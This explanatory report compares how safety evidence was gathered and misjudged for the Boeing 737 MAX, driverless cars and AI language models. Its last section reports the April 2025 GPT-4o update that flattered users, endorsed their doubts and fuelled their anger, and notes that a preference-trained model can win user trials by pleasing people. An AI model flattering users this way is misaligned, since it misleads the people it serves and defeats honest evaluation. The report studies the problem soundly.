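On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX flew from Bali to Jakarta with a replacement vane that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down several times before the crew, who had a third pilot in the cockpit to help them, switched off the electric motor that moved the tail. Mechanics did not find the faulty vane overnight, and the aircraft took off again the next morning as Flight 610. The captain countered MCAS more than twenty times, then handed control to the first officer, who did not counter it strongly enough.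 The aircraft fell into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding order to operators. It reminded pilots to switch off the motor and use a hand-turned wheel if the tail moved when it should not. According to FlightGlobal, the directive did not mention MCAS. Boeing told airlines about the software a few days later.

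At a meeting with the American Airlines pilots' union on 27 November, a Boeing official predicted that a software correction would take perhaps six weeks. An official also argued that a single failure could not defeat MCAS, because the trained pilot was part of the system. A union representative replied that the Lion Air pilots "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane".

### The FAA's estimate of 15 crashes

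On 3 December the FAA estimated the risk of leaving MCAS unchanged. Its standard method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), combines how often a fault is likely to occur over the life of a fleet with the chance that it will cause a crash. The FAA's estimate was 15.4 fatal crashes and about 2,921 deaths over the fleet's life, according to The Columbian. An estimate above 0.02 crashes required at least an airworthiness directive, and the FAA had already issued one.

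The analysts assumed that 4,800 MAX aircraft would eventually be in service. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure gives the fleet's life as 30 years, but Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives it as about 45. Fifteen crashes over those periods would mean one every two or three years. The analysts also assumed that a crash would kill everyone on board, and five people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft.

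The assumption about pilots was the most important. The FAA supposed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly, and do so within 10 seconds, according to Polek (2019), in *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes*. If a crash required only a false activation and a crew that failed to respond, then

expected crashes = false activations × chance that a crew fails

and 15.4 crashes imply 15.4 / 0.01, or 1,540 false activations over the life of the fleet.

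The FAA expected the software to be corrected by July 2019, so the total, which assumes 30 years without a correction, overstates the risk the FAA thought it was taking by keeping the aircraft in service. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, they accumulate 144,000 aircraft-years, so the estimate amounts to about one crash in 9,400 aircraft-years. About 400 aircraft flying for eight months accumulate about 270 aircraft-years. On the FAA's assumptions, the chance of another crash before the correction was therefore about 3 per cent.

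That reassuring figure depends almost entirely on the pilots:

| Crews that fail to respond correctly | Expected crashes over the fleet's life | Expected crashes in the eight months before the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.03 |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 1.4 |

By December 2018 two crews were known to have faced the fault, both on the same Lion Air aircraft, and one of them had crashed. If only one crew in 100 failed, the chance of at least one failure in two attempts would be about 2 per cent. The sample was biased, because nobody would have studied the first flight if the second had not crashed. The Lion Air crews also had less information than crews who had read the directive. Still, these flights were the only evidence from service, and they did not support a failure rate as low as one in 100.

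Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian how he had arrived at such a number for a different analysis. He asked several FAA pilots how often crews would respond wrongly to a particular failure. Their answers varied enormously, so he settled on 1 in 100 as a reasonable figure. Jones said the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative".

### The argument over the decision

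Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended the decision in an interview with House investigators, saying that pilots are part of the system and that the FAA relies on them in many other situations. He regarded the directive as an interim measure while Boeing redesigned the software. Stephen Dickson, who became FAA administrator after both crashes, told a hearing in December 2019 that the agency had not really known the root cause when it made the decision. He later said in written answers that the FAA knew after the Lion Air crash that a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down, and that it had decided on a design change by the time it issued the directive.

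Dickson's written answers weaken his defence. The FAA knew which software Boeing had to change, whereas the officials who let the Comet fly again in 1954 did not know what had destroyed it. Michael Stumo, whose daughter Samya died in the second crash, told the Senate it was debatable whether Boeing and the FAA should have recognised the danger before the Lion Air crash, but that afterwards there was "no excuse" (Stumo (2020), in *Statement of Michael Stumo*). Air Freight News (2020) reported that two senior House Republicans instead stressed that the FAA had followed its certification process and that the assumptions behind its decisions now needed re-evaluating.

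The FAA also had reason to doubt that a written procedure would protect the aircraft. In 2005 a Helios Airways 737 crashed after its crew did not recognise a warning that the cabin was losing pressure. The FAA then ordered crews to put on their oxygen masks whenever that warning sounded. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an FAA inspector was later riding with a major American airline's crew when the warning sounded, and the crew left their masks off. The review advised the FAA to accept less risk after a fatal crash, perhaps 10 to 25 per cent of the risk it normally allows while waiting for a correction.

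Congress later ordered an independent review of the FAA's risk method. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that the FAA compared single best estimates with its thresholds without fully accounting for the uncertainty in those estimates. The FAA also had no documented process that required an independent check of the results. The reviewers learned that the agency had only one recognised expert in the method, and FAA management refused to discuss the MAX analysis with them.

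In January 2019, nearly 20 months after the MAX entered service, FAA engineers began asking Boeing detailed questions about MCAS. They wrote that an independent reviewer could not have understood from Boeing's safety assessment how the software worked or interacted with other systems. Their report was still with management when the second MAX crashed, according to The Columbian. Boeing had meanwhile delivered nearly 150 more aircraft, bringing the MAX fleet to 387.

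### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 and the grounding

On 10 March 2019 a vane on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the crew switched off the electric motor, as the directive instructed. But the engines were still near take-off power, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the crew could not turn the trim wheel by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the MAX training programme did not specifically teach pilots how speed affects the force needed to turn the wheel.

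The FAA's estimate implied only about a 1 per cent chance of another such crash between 3 December and 10 March. By then, the MAX had had about two fatal crashes per million flights, compared with one per 10 million for the previous 737, according to Dow Jones' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* (2019).

China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the European Union followed a day later. The FAA waited until 13 March. According to the inspector general, early information about how the crew had set up the aircraft led FAA officials to think that MCAS might not be involved (AVweb). They wanted evidence that the two accidents were alike before grounding the aircraft, although they already knew that MCAS was dangerous. Dickson later told Congress that the earlier decision to keep the MAX flying "did not achieve the result that it needed to achieve" (CJME).

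### Return to service and the 2020 law

The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020, after 20 months. Its staff had identified seven safety issues, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022). The new software compares the readings from both vanes and disables MCAS if they disagree. MCAS now moves the tail only once each time the angle becomes too high, and never farther than the pilot can counteract by pulling on the control column. Boeing also made the two flight control computers check each other. Before flying passengers, pilots had to practise in a simulator, and airlines had to test the sensors on each aircraft.

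A Senate investigation reported that during this work Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure (Senate Commerce Committee). This was a serious fault in the evidence, though the new design relies much less on quick pilot reactions than the old one.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It restricts what the FAA may delegate until the agency has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave, and it gives the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf. It also requires newly certified airliners to have a modern system for alerting crews to faults. Congress later exempted two more versions of the MAX from this requirement, provided Boeing added other safety features.

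The FAA has been slow to carry out parts of the law. It had 60 days to issue a policy on appeals against certification decisions, but the policy did not take effect until January 2023, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. That spring the inspector general was still urging the FAA to update its guidance on estimating risk, the Flight Safety Foundation (2023) reported.

### The criminal case and the door plug

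In January 2021 federal prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA by misleading the agency's training officials about MCAS. The prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing paid $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, and improved its compliance. In 2022 a jury acquitted Mark Forkner, the former chief technical pilot for the 737 and the only person to stand trial.

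In January 2024, two days before that agreement was due to expire, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. Nobody died, partly because the seats beside the opening were empty. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts during a repair and not put them back.

Before investigators had confirmed the cause, Downer argued in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that the door-plug failure would be unusual for a modern airliner because it would not be what he elsewhere calls an epistemic accident. Securing bolts requires reliable work and inspection, not new knowledge. Downer considers the faults behind the MAX crashes avoidable too, and the evidence supports this. Boeing had identified a false reading from one vane as a possible fault, and its test pilot had shown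 that a crew might react too slowly.

The Justice Department said in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. In 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute in return for more than $1.1 billion in payments and safety spending. The judge dismissed the case that November, despite doubting that dismissal was in the public interest. Victims' families asked an appeals court to revive it.

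After the door plug failure, the FAA limited MAX production to 38 a month. In autumn 2025 it raised the limit to 42 and let Boeing resume some of the final checks on individual aircraft, which the agency had taken over in 2019.

The FAA still relies on pilots to manage some hazards until manufacturers can remove them. In 2023 smoke from damaged engines entered two MAX aircraft. The inspector general found that the FAA had followed its policy but training simulators did not reproduce the smoke, according to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*. The inspector general urged the FAA to monitor how long the permanent fix would take, since Boeing was still adding to the number of aircraft that would need it.

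## Self-driving cars: how many miles it takes to show a driver is safe

Boeing and the FAA counted on pilots to step in when MCAS went wrong. A driverless taxi has nobody at the controls, so its software has to handle every situation on the road. Waymo, the largest American operator, is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. That is still too little driving to show directly whether the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, even though few machines in this history gained so much service experience so quickly.

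### Why engineers cannot check the driving by reading the software

An engineer who suspected a fault in the Therac-25 could read its code and find the counter that returned to zero. Much of a driverless car's software cannot be checked this way because it consists of neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers that a computer adjusted while training on recorded examples. The networks use data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to label the objects around the car and predict where they will go. Other software then chooses a path. Engineers can read every number in the networks, but they cannot work out from the numbers what the car will do when a man carrying a mattress steps off the kerb.

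Engineers test self-driving cars in simulation, where they can replay a recorded drive, make a cyclist faster or a pedestrian later, and run the scene thousands of times. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. But simulated road users behave as programmers expect them to. On a closed track the cars and the physics are real, but engineers still have to think of each scene before staging it. Only public roads produce situations that nobody planned, and testing there puts people at risk who never agreed to take part.

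### Kalra and Paddock's calculation

By the end of 2015, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, with trained drivers on board. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American policy institute, calculated how many miles it would take to show that driverless cars are safe. They started from the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, driverless cars would need to drive about 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year, so this would take about 12.5 years.

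Even a car twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test, because it would have about a 78 per cent chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Measuring the death rate precisely takes far longer. If deaths occur at random, the 95 per cent range around a count of x deaths is roughly x ± 1.96√x. For the range to stay within 20 per cent of the count, x must be (1.96 / 0.2)², or 96. At the human rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, which the same fleet would take 400 years to drive.

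Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a car that really was 20 per cent safer would have to drive to have an 80 per cent chance of proving it. They repeated each calculation for injuries and crashes, which are much more common:

| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence, | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| that the rate is no higher than for humans, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
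| the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| that the car is 20% safer than humans | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Proving from deaths that a car is only 5 per cent safer than a human driver would take 215 billion miles. All these figures are based on a fixed, known human death rate, but that rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at between 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014.

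Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot show that self-driving cars are safe before release by test-driving alone. They recommended other kinds of testing, pilot schemes, and regulations that change as evidence comes in.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher on a system-safety mailing list considered the calculation's starting point unrealistic. It uses only a car's mileage, but nobody would build a self-driving car without taking many other precautions. Even when the researcher's group allowed for evidence from those precautions, strong safety claims remained hard to prove.

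### Estimating deaths from injuries

Road crashes cause about 70 reported injuries for every death, so testers can measure a fleet's injury rate much sooner than its death rate. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes for the same reason. He pointed out that driverless cars will still have seat belts and airbags, which keep most crashes from killing anyone.

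To infer deaths from injuries, we have to assume that the software's injury crashes are about as deadly as those of human drivers. The assumption does not need to be exact. If a fleet has 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, its death rate would equal theirs only if its injury crashes were 5.6 times (1/0.18) as likely to kill.

That seems unlikely on city streets, though software can fail in ways people seldom do. A driver who notices a hazard late will often brake before hitting it, while a car that hasn't recognised the hazard may hit it at full speed. Seat belts and airbags don't protect pedestrians.

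### Waymo's record

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. Its figures through June 2026 are:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| With any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| With an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The top row is based on about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the benchmark rate. With so few crashes, Waymo may have been lucky, but even if its long-run rate were nine crashes over this distance, that would still be about 85 per cent fewer than the benchmark.

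Waymo does not publish a comparison for deaths because its cars have not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human driving over the same distance would have led to about three deaths. Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car hit stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo. The company's comparisons count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

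The result depends partly on the choice of human benchmark. Waymo bases its benchmark on police records from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Human drivers then have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rates in the two cities are similar, at 0.67 and 0.56. If we used the Phoenix benchmark everywhere, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be 66 per cent instead of 82.

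Waymo also raises the figure for human drivers to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, nobody reports to the police. Without this correction the reduction would be about 74 per cent. The airbag comparison shows an 82 per cent reduction without any such correction, so the adjustment does not explain the result.

The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, and a regulator could reasonably ask for a stricter one. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024, for example, refers to the standard of a careful and competent human driver. Waymo has no crash rate for such drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. Insurance claims allow a comparison with newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found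 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90 per cent fewer than for people driving the latest models.

Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo's employees also wrote most of the studies, though journals have reviewed the methods and anyone can download the data. The count of serious injuries may rise, because Waymo leaves out cases until it obtains a police report. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all companies that file federal reports, without relying on mileage. It cannot show how often the cars crash, but its results fit Waymo's finding that intersection crashes and single-vehicle crashes fell especially sharply.

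Together, these findings are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than the average driver on the same city streets. They are much weaker evidence of how safe the cars are in snow, on freeways or in cities where Waymo has not driven.

### Whether old miles count for new software

The 271 million miles combine every version of Waymo's software and hardware. The company says that splitting them into smaller groups would give less certain results, and that researchers studying automatic braking also combine different systems. Strictly, though, the count restarts with each release, as it does after any change to a tested machine.

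Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, a version that stays in use for eleven weeks covers about 43 million miles. That is enough to notice a large change in the injury rate, but human drivers would average only about half a death over the same distance.

Before each release, Waymo relies on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It uses the road record to check whether this process has worked so far. The pooled miles are good evidence for that, but weaker evidence about the next release, because software's design is less stable than that of an airliner's wing, and a small edit can change what the car does in a situation the programmer was not thinking about.

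The vehicles are changing too. In August 2026 Waymo opened its new Ojai vans to all riders in three cities (Washenko, 2026).

### Nader, self-certification and recall

Waymo could collect these miles because American law does not require a federal agency to approve a new car before it goes on the road. The system dates from the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. In November 1965 Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of neglecting known ways to protect people in crashes. Its first chapter attacked the Chevrolet Corvair, whose rear wheels could tuck under the car in a hard turn. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and in March 1966 its president apologised before a Senate subcommittee. Congress passed the act that September.

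Nader may have been unfair to the Corvair. Government tests published in 1972 found that it was no more likely to roll over than similar cars. But good evidence supported his wider complaint about missing seat belts and rigid steering columns. Deaths fell from about 5.5 per 100 million miles in 1966 to 1.09 in 2013, although better roads and less drink-driving also contributed.

Under the act, the government writes safety standards and each maker certifies that its own cars meet them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys some models and tests them after they go on sale. A maker that finds a safety defect must report it and notify owners, and since 1974 it has also had to offer a free remedy. NHTSA can order a recall, but if the maker refuses, the agency has to prove the defect in court, so the burden of proof falls mostly on the agency.

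This was still the system in late 2026. The standards cover brakes, lights and crash protection, but not how well software drives. For that, NHTSA relies on investigations, recalls and a 2021 order requiring companies to report crashes involving automated driving. On 23 January 2026, for instance, a Waymo hit and slightly injured a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo told NHTSA the same day, and the agency opened an investigation.

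In the European Union, a maker needs type approval from a national authority before it can sell a model. Under a 2022 EU regulation, the authority examines the evidence for a driverless system, audits how the company manages safety and has the vehicle tested. The maker must also report on how the system performs in use. European officials can demand evidence before a model poses any risk to the public. But a new model will not yet have driven 275 million miles, so they too depend on simulation, track tests and small trials.

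### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car going 39 miles per hour hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a crash with a self-driving car.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, found that the car's sensors had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software variously labelled her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

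The software calculated 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms kept making the car brake. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. The human driver who was supposed to take over was looking at her phone.

Uber's cars had driven about two million miles by the end of 2017. Human drivers cause about 0.02 deaths over that distance, so the record could not have shown whether the cars were dangerous. But several of the cars' faults were in rules that programmers had written, and a reviewer could have found one of them without any road testing by asking what happened when the software changed an object's label.

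The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and criticised Uber's poor safety culture. Uber removed the delay, made the software keep its tracking history, turned Volvo's braking back on and put a second person in each car. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. The NTSB urged NHTSA to make companies submit safety assessments, until then voluntary, before testing on public roads.

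### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had driven more than five million miles without human drivers by the autumn of 2023. On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, causing serious injuries.

The software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. Moving out of traffic is usually sensible after a minor collision of that kind, but the car had not detected that a person was underneath it.

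Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay still after such a collision. In its recall notice, the company estimated that a similar crash could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a fleet has a 61 to 95 per cent chance of driving five million miles without one.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the company had not at first disclosed that the car had dragged the woman. NHTSA later fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, and the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Regulators who rely on recalls need the maker to tell them what happened.

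### Waymo and school buses, 2025 and 2026

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights to let children on or off. Waymo's software had long had a feature to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on.

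The feature and the new prediction method each had a reasonable purpose, and the fault appeared only when Waymo combined them. The miles its cars had driven before that release provided no evidence about the combination.

The first known case of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus was on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The crash-reporting order was little help because there had been no crash. Waymo's engineers identified the cause that month and updated every car between 5 and 17 November. In December the company formally recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. A carmaker that had to call owners back to a garage could not have fixed its cars nearly as fast.

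But the cars kept passing school buses. Austin's school district wrote that five incidents had happened after Waymo assured it that updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. The district asked Waymo to stop running its cars while children were getting on and off buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo refused because it believed the updates were enough.

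A later case had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that on 12 January 2026 a Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. The November update had corrected the software's priorities, but it could not prevent a person from answering wrongly. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported that another Waymo passed an Austin bus on 25 March.

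Five human drivers passed the same bus on 12 January. Education Week (2026) cites an estimate that Americans break these laws 42 million times a year, which is about once every 76,000 miles of driving. Austin's school district has documented 19 violations by Waymo, whose cars had driven 21 million miles in the city by June 2026. The national figure comes from surveys, so the two counts are not strictly comparable, but Waymo's cars probably pass buses illegally less often than people do. However, a software fault is present in every car that runs the same release, while one person's misjudgment doesn't affect other drivers.

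On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents happened after the company said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). If so, later changes may have fixed what the recall did not, though schools were on summer holiday for part of that time.

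### State permits and the freeway ban

Some states can act more quickly than NHTSA because they require permits. In California, a driverless taxi company needs one permit from the DMV and another from the Public Utilities Commission, which allowed Waymo to expand to Sacramento and San Diego in August 2026 (Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). Since July 2026, the state's police have also been able to issue the company a formal notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

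Two months before that approval, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after more than a dozen incidents involving closed construction zones on freeways (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). It stopped using freeways while it worked on a correction. By November its cars were back on freeways, and they had problems at construction zones on Highway 101. On 17 November the DMV ordered them off California's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*).

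Within days Waymo issued two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One was again for entering closed freeway lanes, and the other for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo's published comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so it could not have revealed the freeway problem.

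## AI models released in stages and corrected after release

Waymo needs permits to run driverless taxis in California, so the state could order its cars off the freeways. A company that releases a language model there needs no permit and decides for itself when the model is ready. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, argues that no set of tests can find every fault before release and that it has to learn from how people use its models.

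### Why developers cannot read behaviour from the design

A language model, like much of a driverless car's software, is a neural network that developers train rather than write line by line. They first train it to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, and then train it on examples of good answers. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, a scoring system rates the answers, and a computer adjusts the model's billions of numbers to make highly rated answers more likely. Developers choose the text, the examples and the scoring system, but they do not design how the numbers produce an answer.

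In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, repeats a colleague's remark that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million concepts inside one of its medium-sized models, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. By that estimate they had found 3 per cent at most. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, quoted in Computer Weekly, says that even developers often find it hard to predict how a model will behave.

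Amodei calls this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. Steamboats may be a precedent, but their builders could at least calculate the stress in a boiler plate, and they knew that a boiler that held 165 psi would hold 110. AI developers have no such rule. A model that refuses a dangerous request may comply when the same request is worded differently, and testers can discover this only by trying.

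### GPT-2 and the first staged release, 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could write a few coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI worried that people would use it for propaganda and spam, so the company at first released only the smallest of four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, describes staged release as a way to allow time to study risks and benefits as the models got bigger.

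Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from three of the versions:

| Released in 2019 | Parameters (numbers adjusted in training) | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1,558 million | 6.91 |

In August OpenAI said it planned to release the largest version within months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the August version could change its mind. It became more willing to go ahead when the largest version's Cornell scores were only slightly higher than the August version's. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector caught only about 95 per cent of the largest version's text, which the company considered too low a rate to rely on. OpenAI released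 the model anyway and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

That was weak evidence of safety, since people could download GPT-2 and use it without OpenAI's knowledge. The company admitted it could not be aware of every threat. Its control was also limited. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and other developers released larger models before November. OpenAI could not have recalled the downloaded copies if the last stage had gone badly.

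### GPT-3 and the misuse nobody had planned for

In June 2020 OpenAI began letting customers send requests to its next model, GPT-3, which it kept on its own computers. The company could now watch how people used the model and cut off anyone who abused it.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but the hundreds of people it stopped from misusing GPT-3 had a much wider range of purposes, including advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI had also limited the length of the model's answers because earlier propagandists had written long articles. When it tried allowing longer answers, people broke the rules about as often as before, and OpenAI came to think that short posts might be the greater danger.

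This is good evidence for learning from use. OpenAI had the wrong idea of the hazard and corrected it by watching customers, without serious damage. But the company could see this kind of misuse in its own records, and most of it did limited harm before somebody noticed.

### The 2025 doctrine and Brundage's objection

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, set out iterative deployment as a general principle. OpenAI wrote that it had once expected human-level AI to arrive in a sudden leap, for which developers could only practise by treating weaker models with great caution, and that it had withheld GPT-2 for this reason. It now expected steady progress, in which developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe. It cautioned that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and said it might restrict a sufficiently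 risky model to trusted users or test it only in a controlled setting.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, worked on the GPT-2 release and is the first listed author of the 2022 account. According to *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), he said that none of the caution over GPT-2 had depended on expecting a sudden leap. He said OpenAI was already practicing iterative deployment when it released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. His main worry was that if OpenAI remembered GPT-2 as a false alarm, the burden of proof would fall on people who wanted to delay a later model. They would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and without it the company would "just keep shipping".

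The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage. OpenAI's posts that August and November discuss propaganda, detection and bias, but not a leap to human-level AI. But the process was a little less orderly than Brundage described. MIT Technology Review reported at the time that OpenAI first withheld the full model, then adopted the term "staged release" a few months later, in May.

OpenAI seems to have since softened the passage. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes a version in which the company said it had treated its early systems with "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power". In the current post, OpenAI calls this "outsized caution" and says that safety lessons came from it.

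Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases often and changes little each time. An airliner's record is useful because its design is similarly stable. But in April 2025 OpenAI released an update that it expected to be fairly subtle and had to withdraw it within days.

### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI had already updated the model's personality and helpfulness several times. The new update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them added a score based on whether users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

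The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short account published within days, said the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that people tend to reward agreeable answers and that the changes together had probably weakened the main score that had kept flattery in check. The faults in Waymo's school bus software also came from combining two changes that were each reasonable.

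OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before release:

- Automated tests of its ability and behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured flattery.
- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Flattery was not on their list of things to look for, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

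The company followed the numbers rather than a few people's impressions, mainly because users had liked the model, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The user trial was not fully independent of the model's training. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to get favorable ones. A model that had learned to please people at the expense of honesty would do well in such a trial. De Havilland's tests had a similar flaw, because the company tested for fatigue on a piece of Comet cabin that its earlier strength tests had toughened.

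OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, users' reactions and internal data showed that something was wrong. That night the company changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Few of the makers covered in this report could have withdrawn a product from hundreds of millions of people in under a week.

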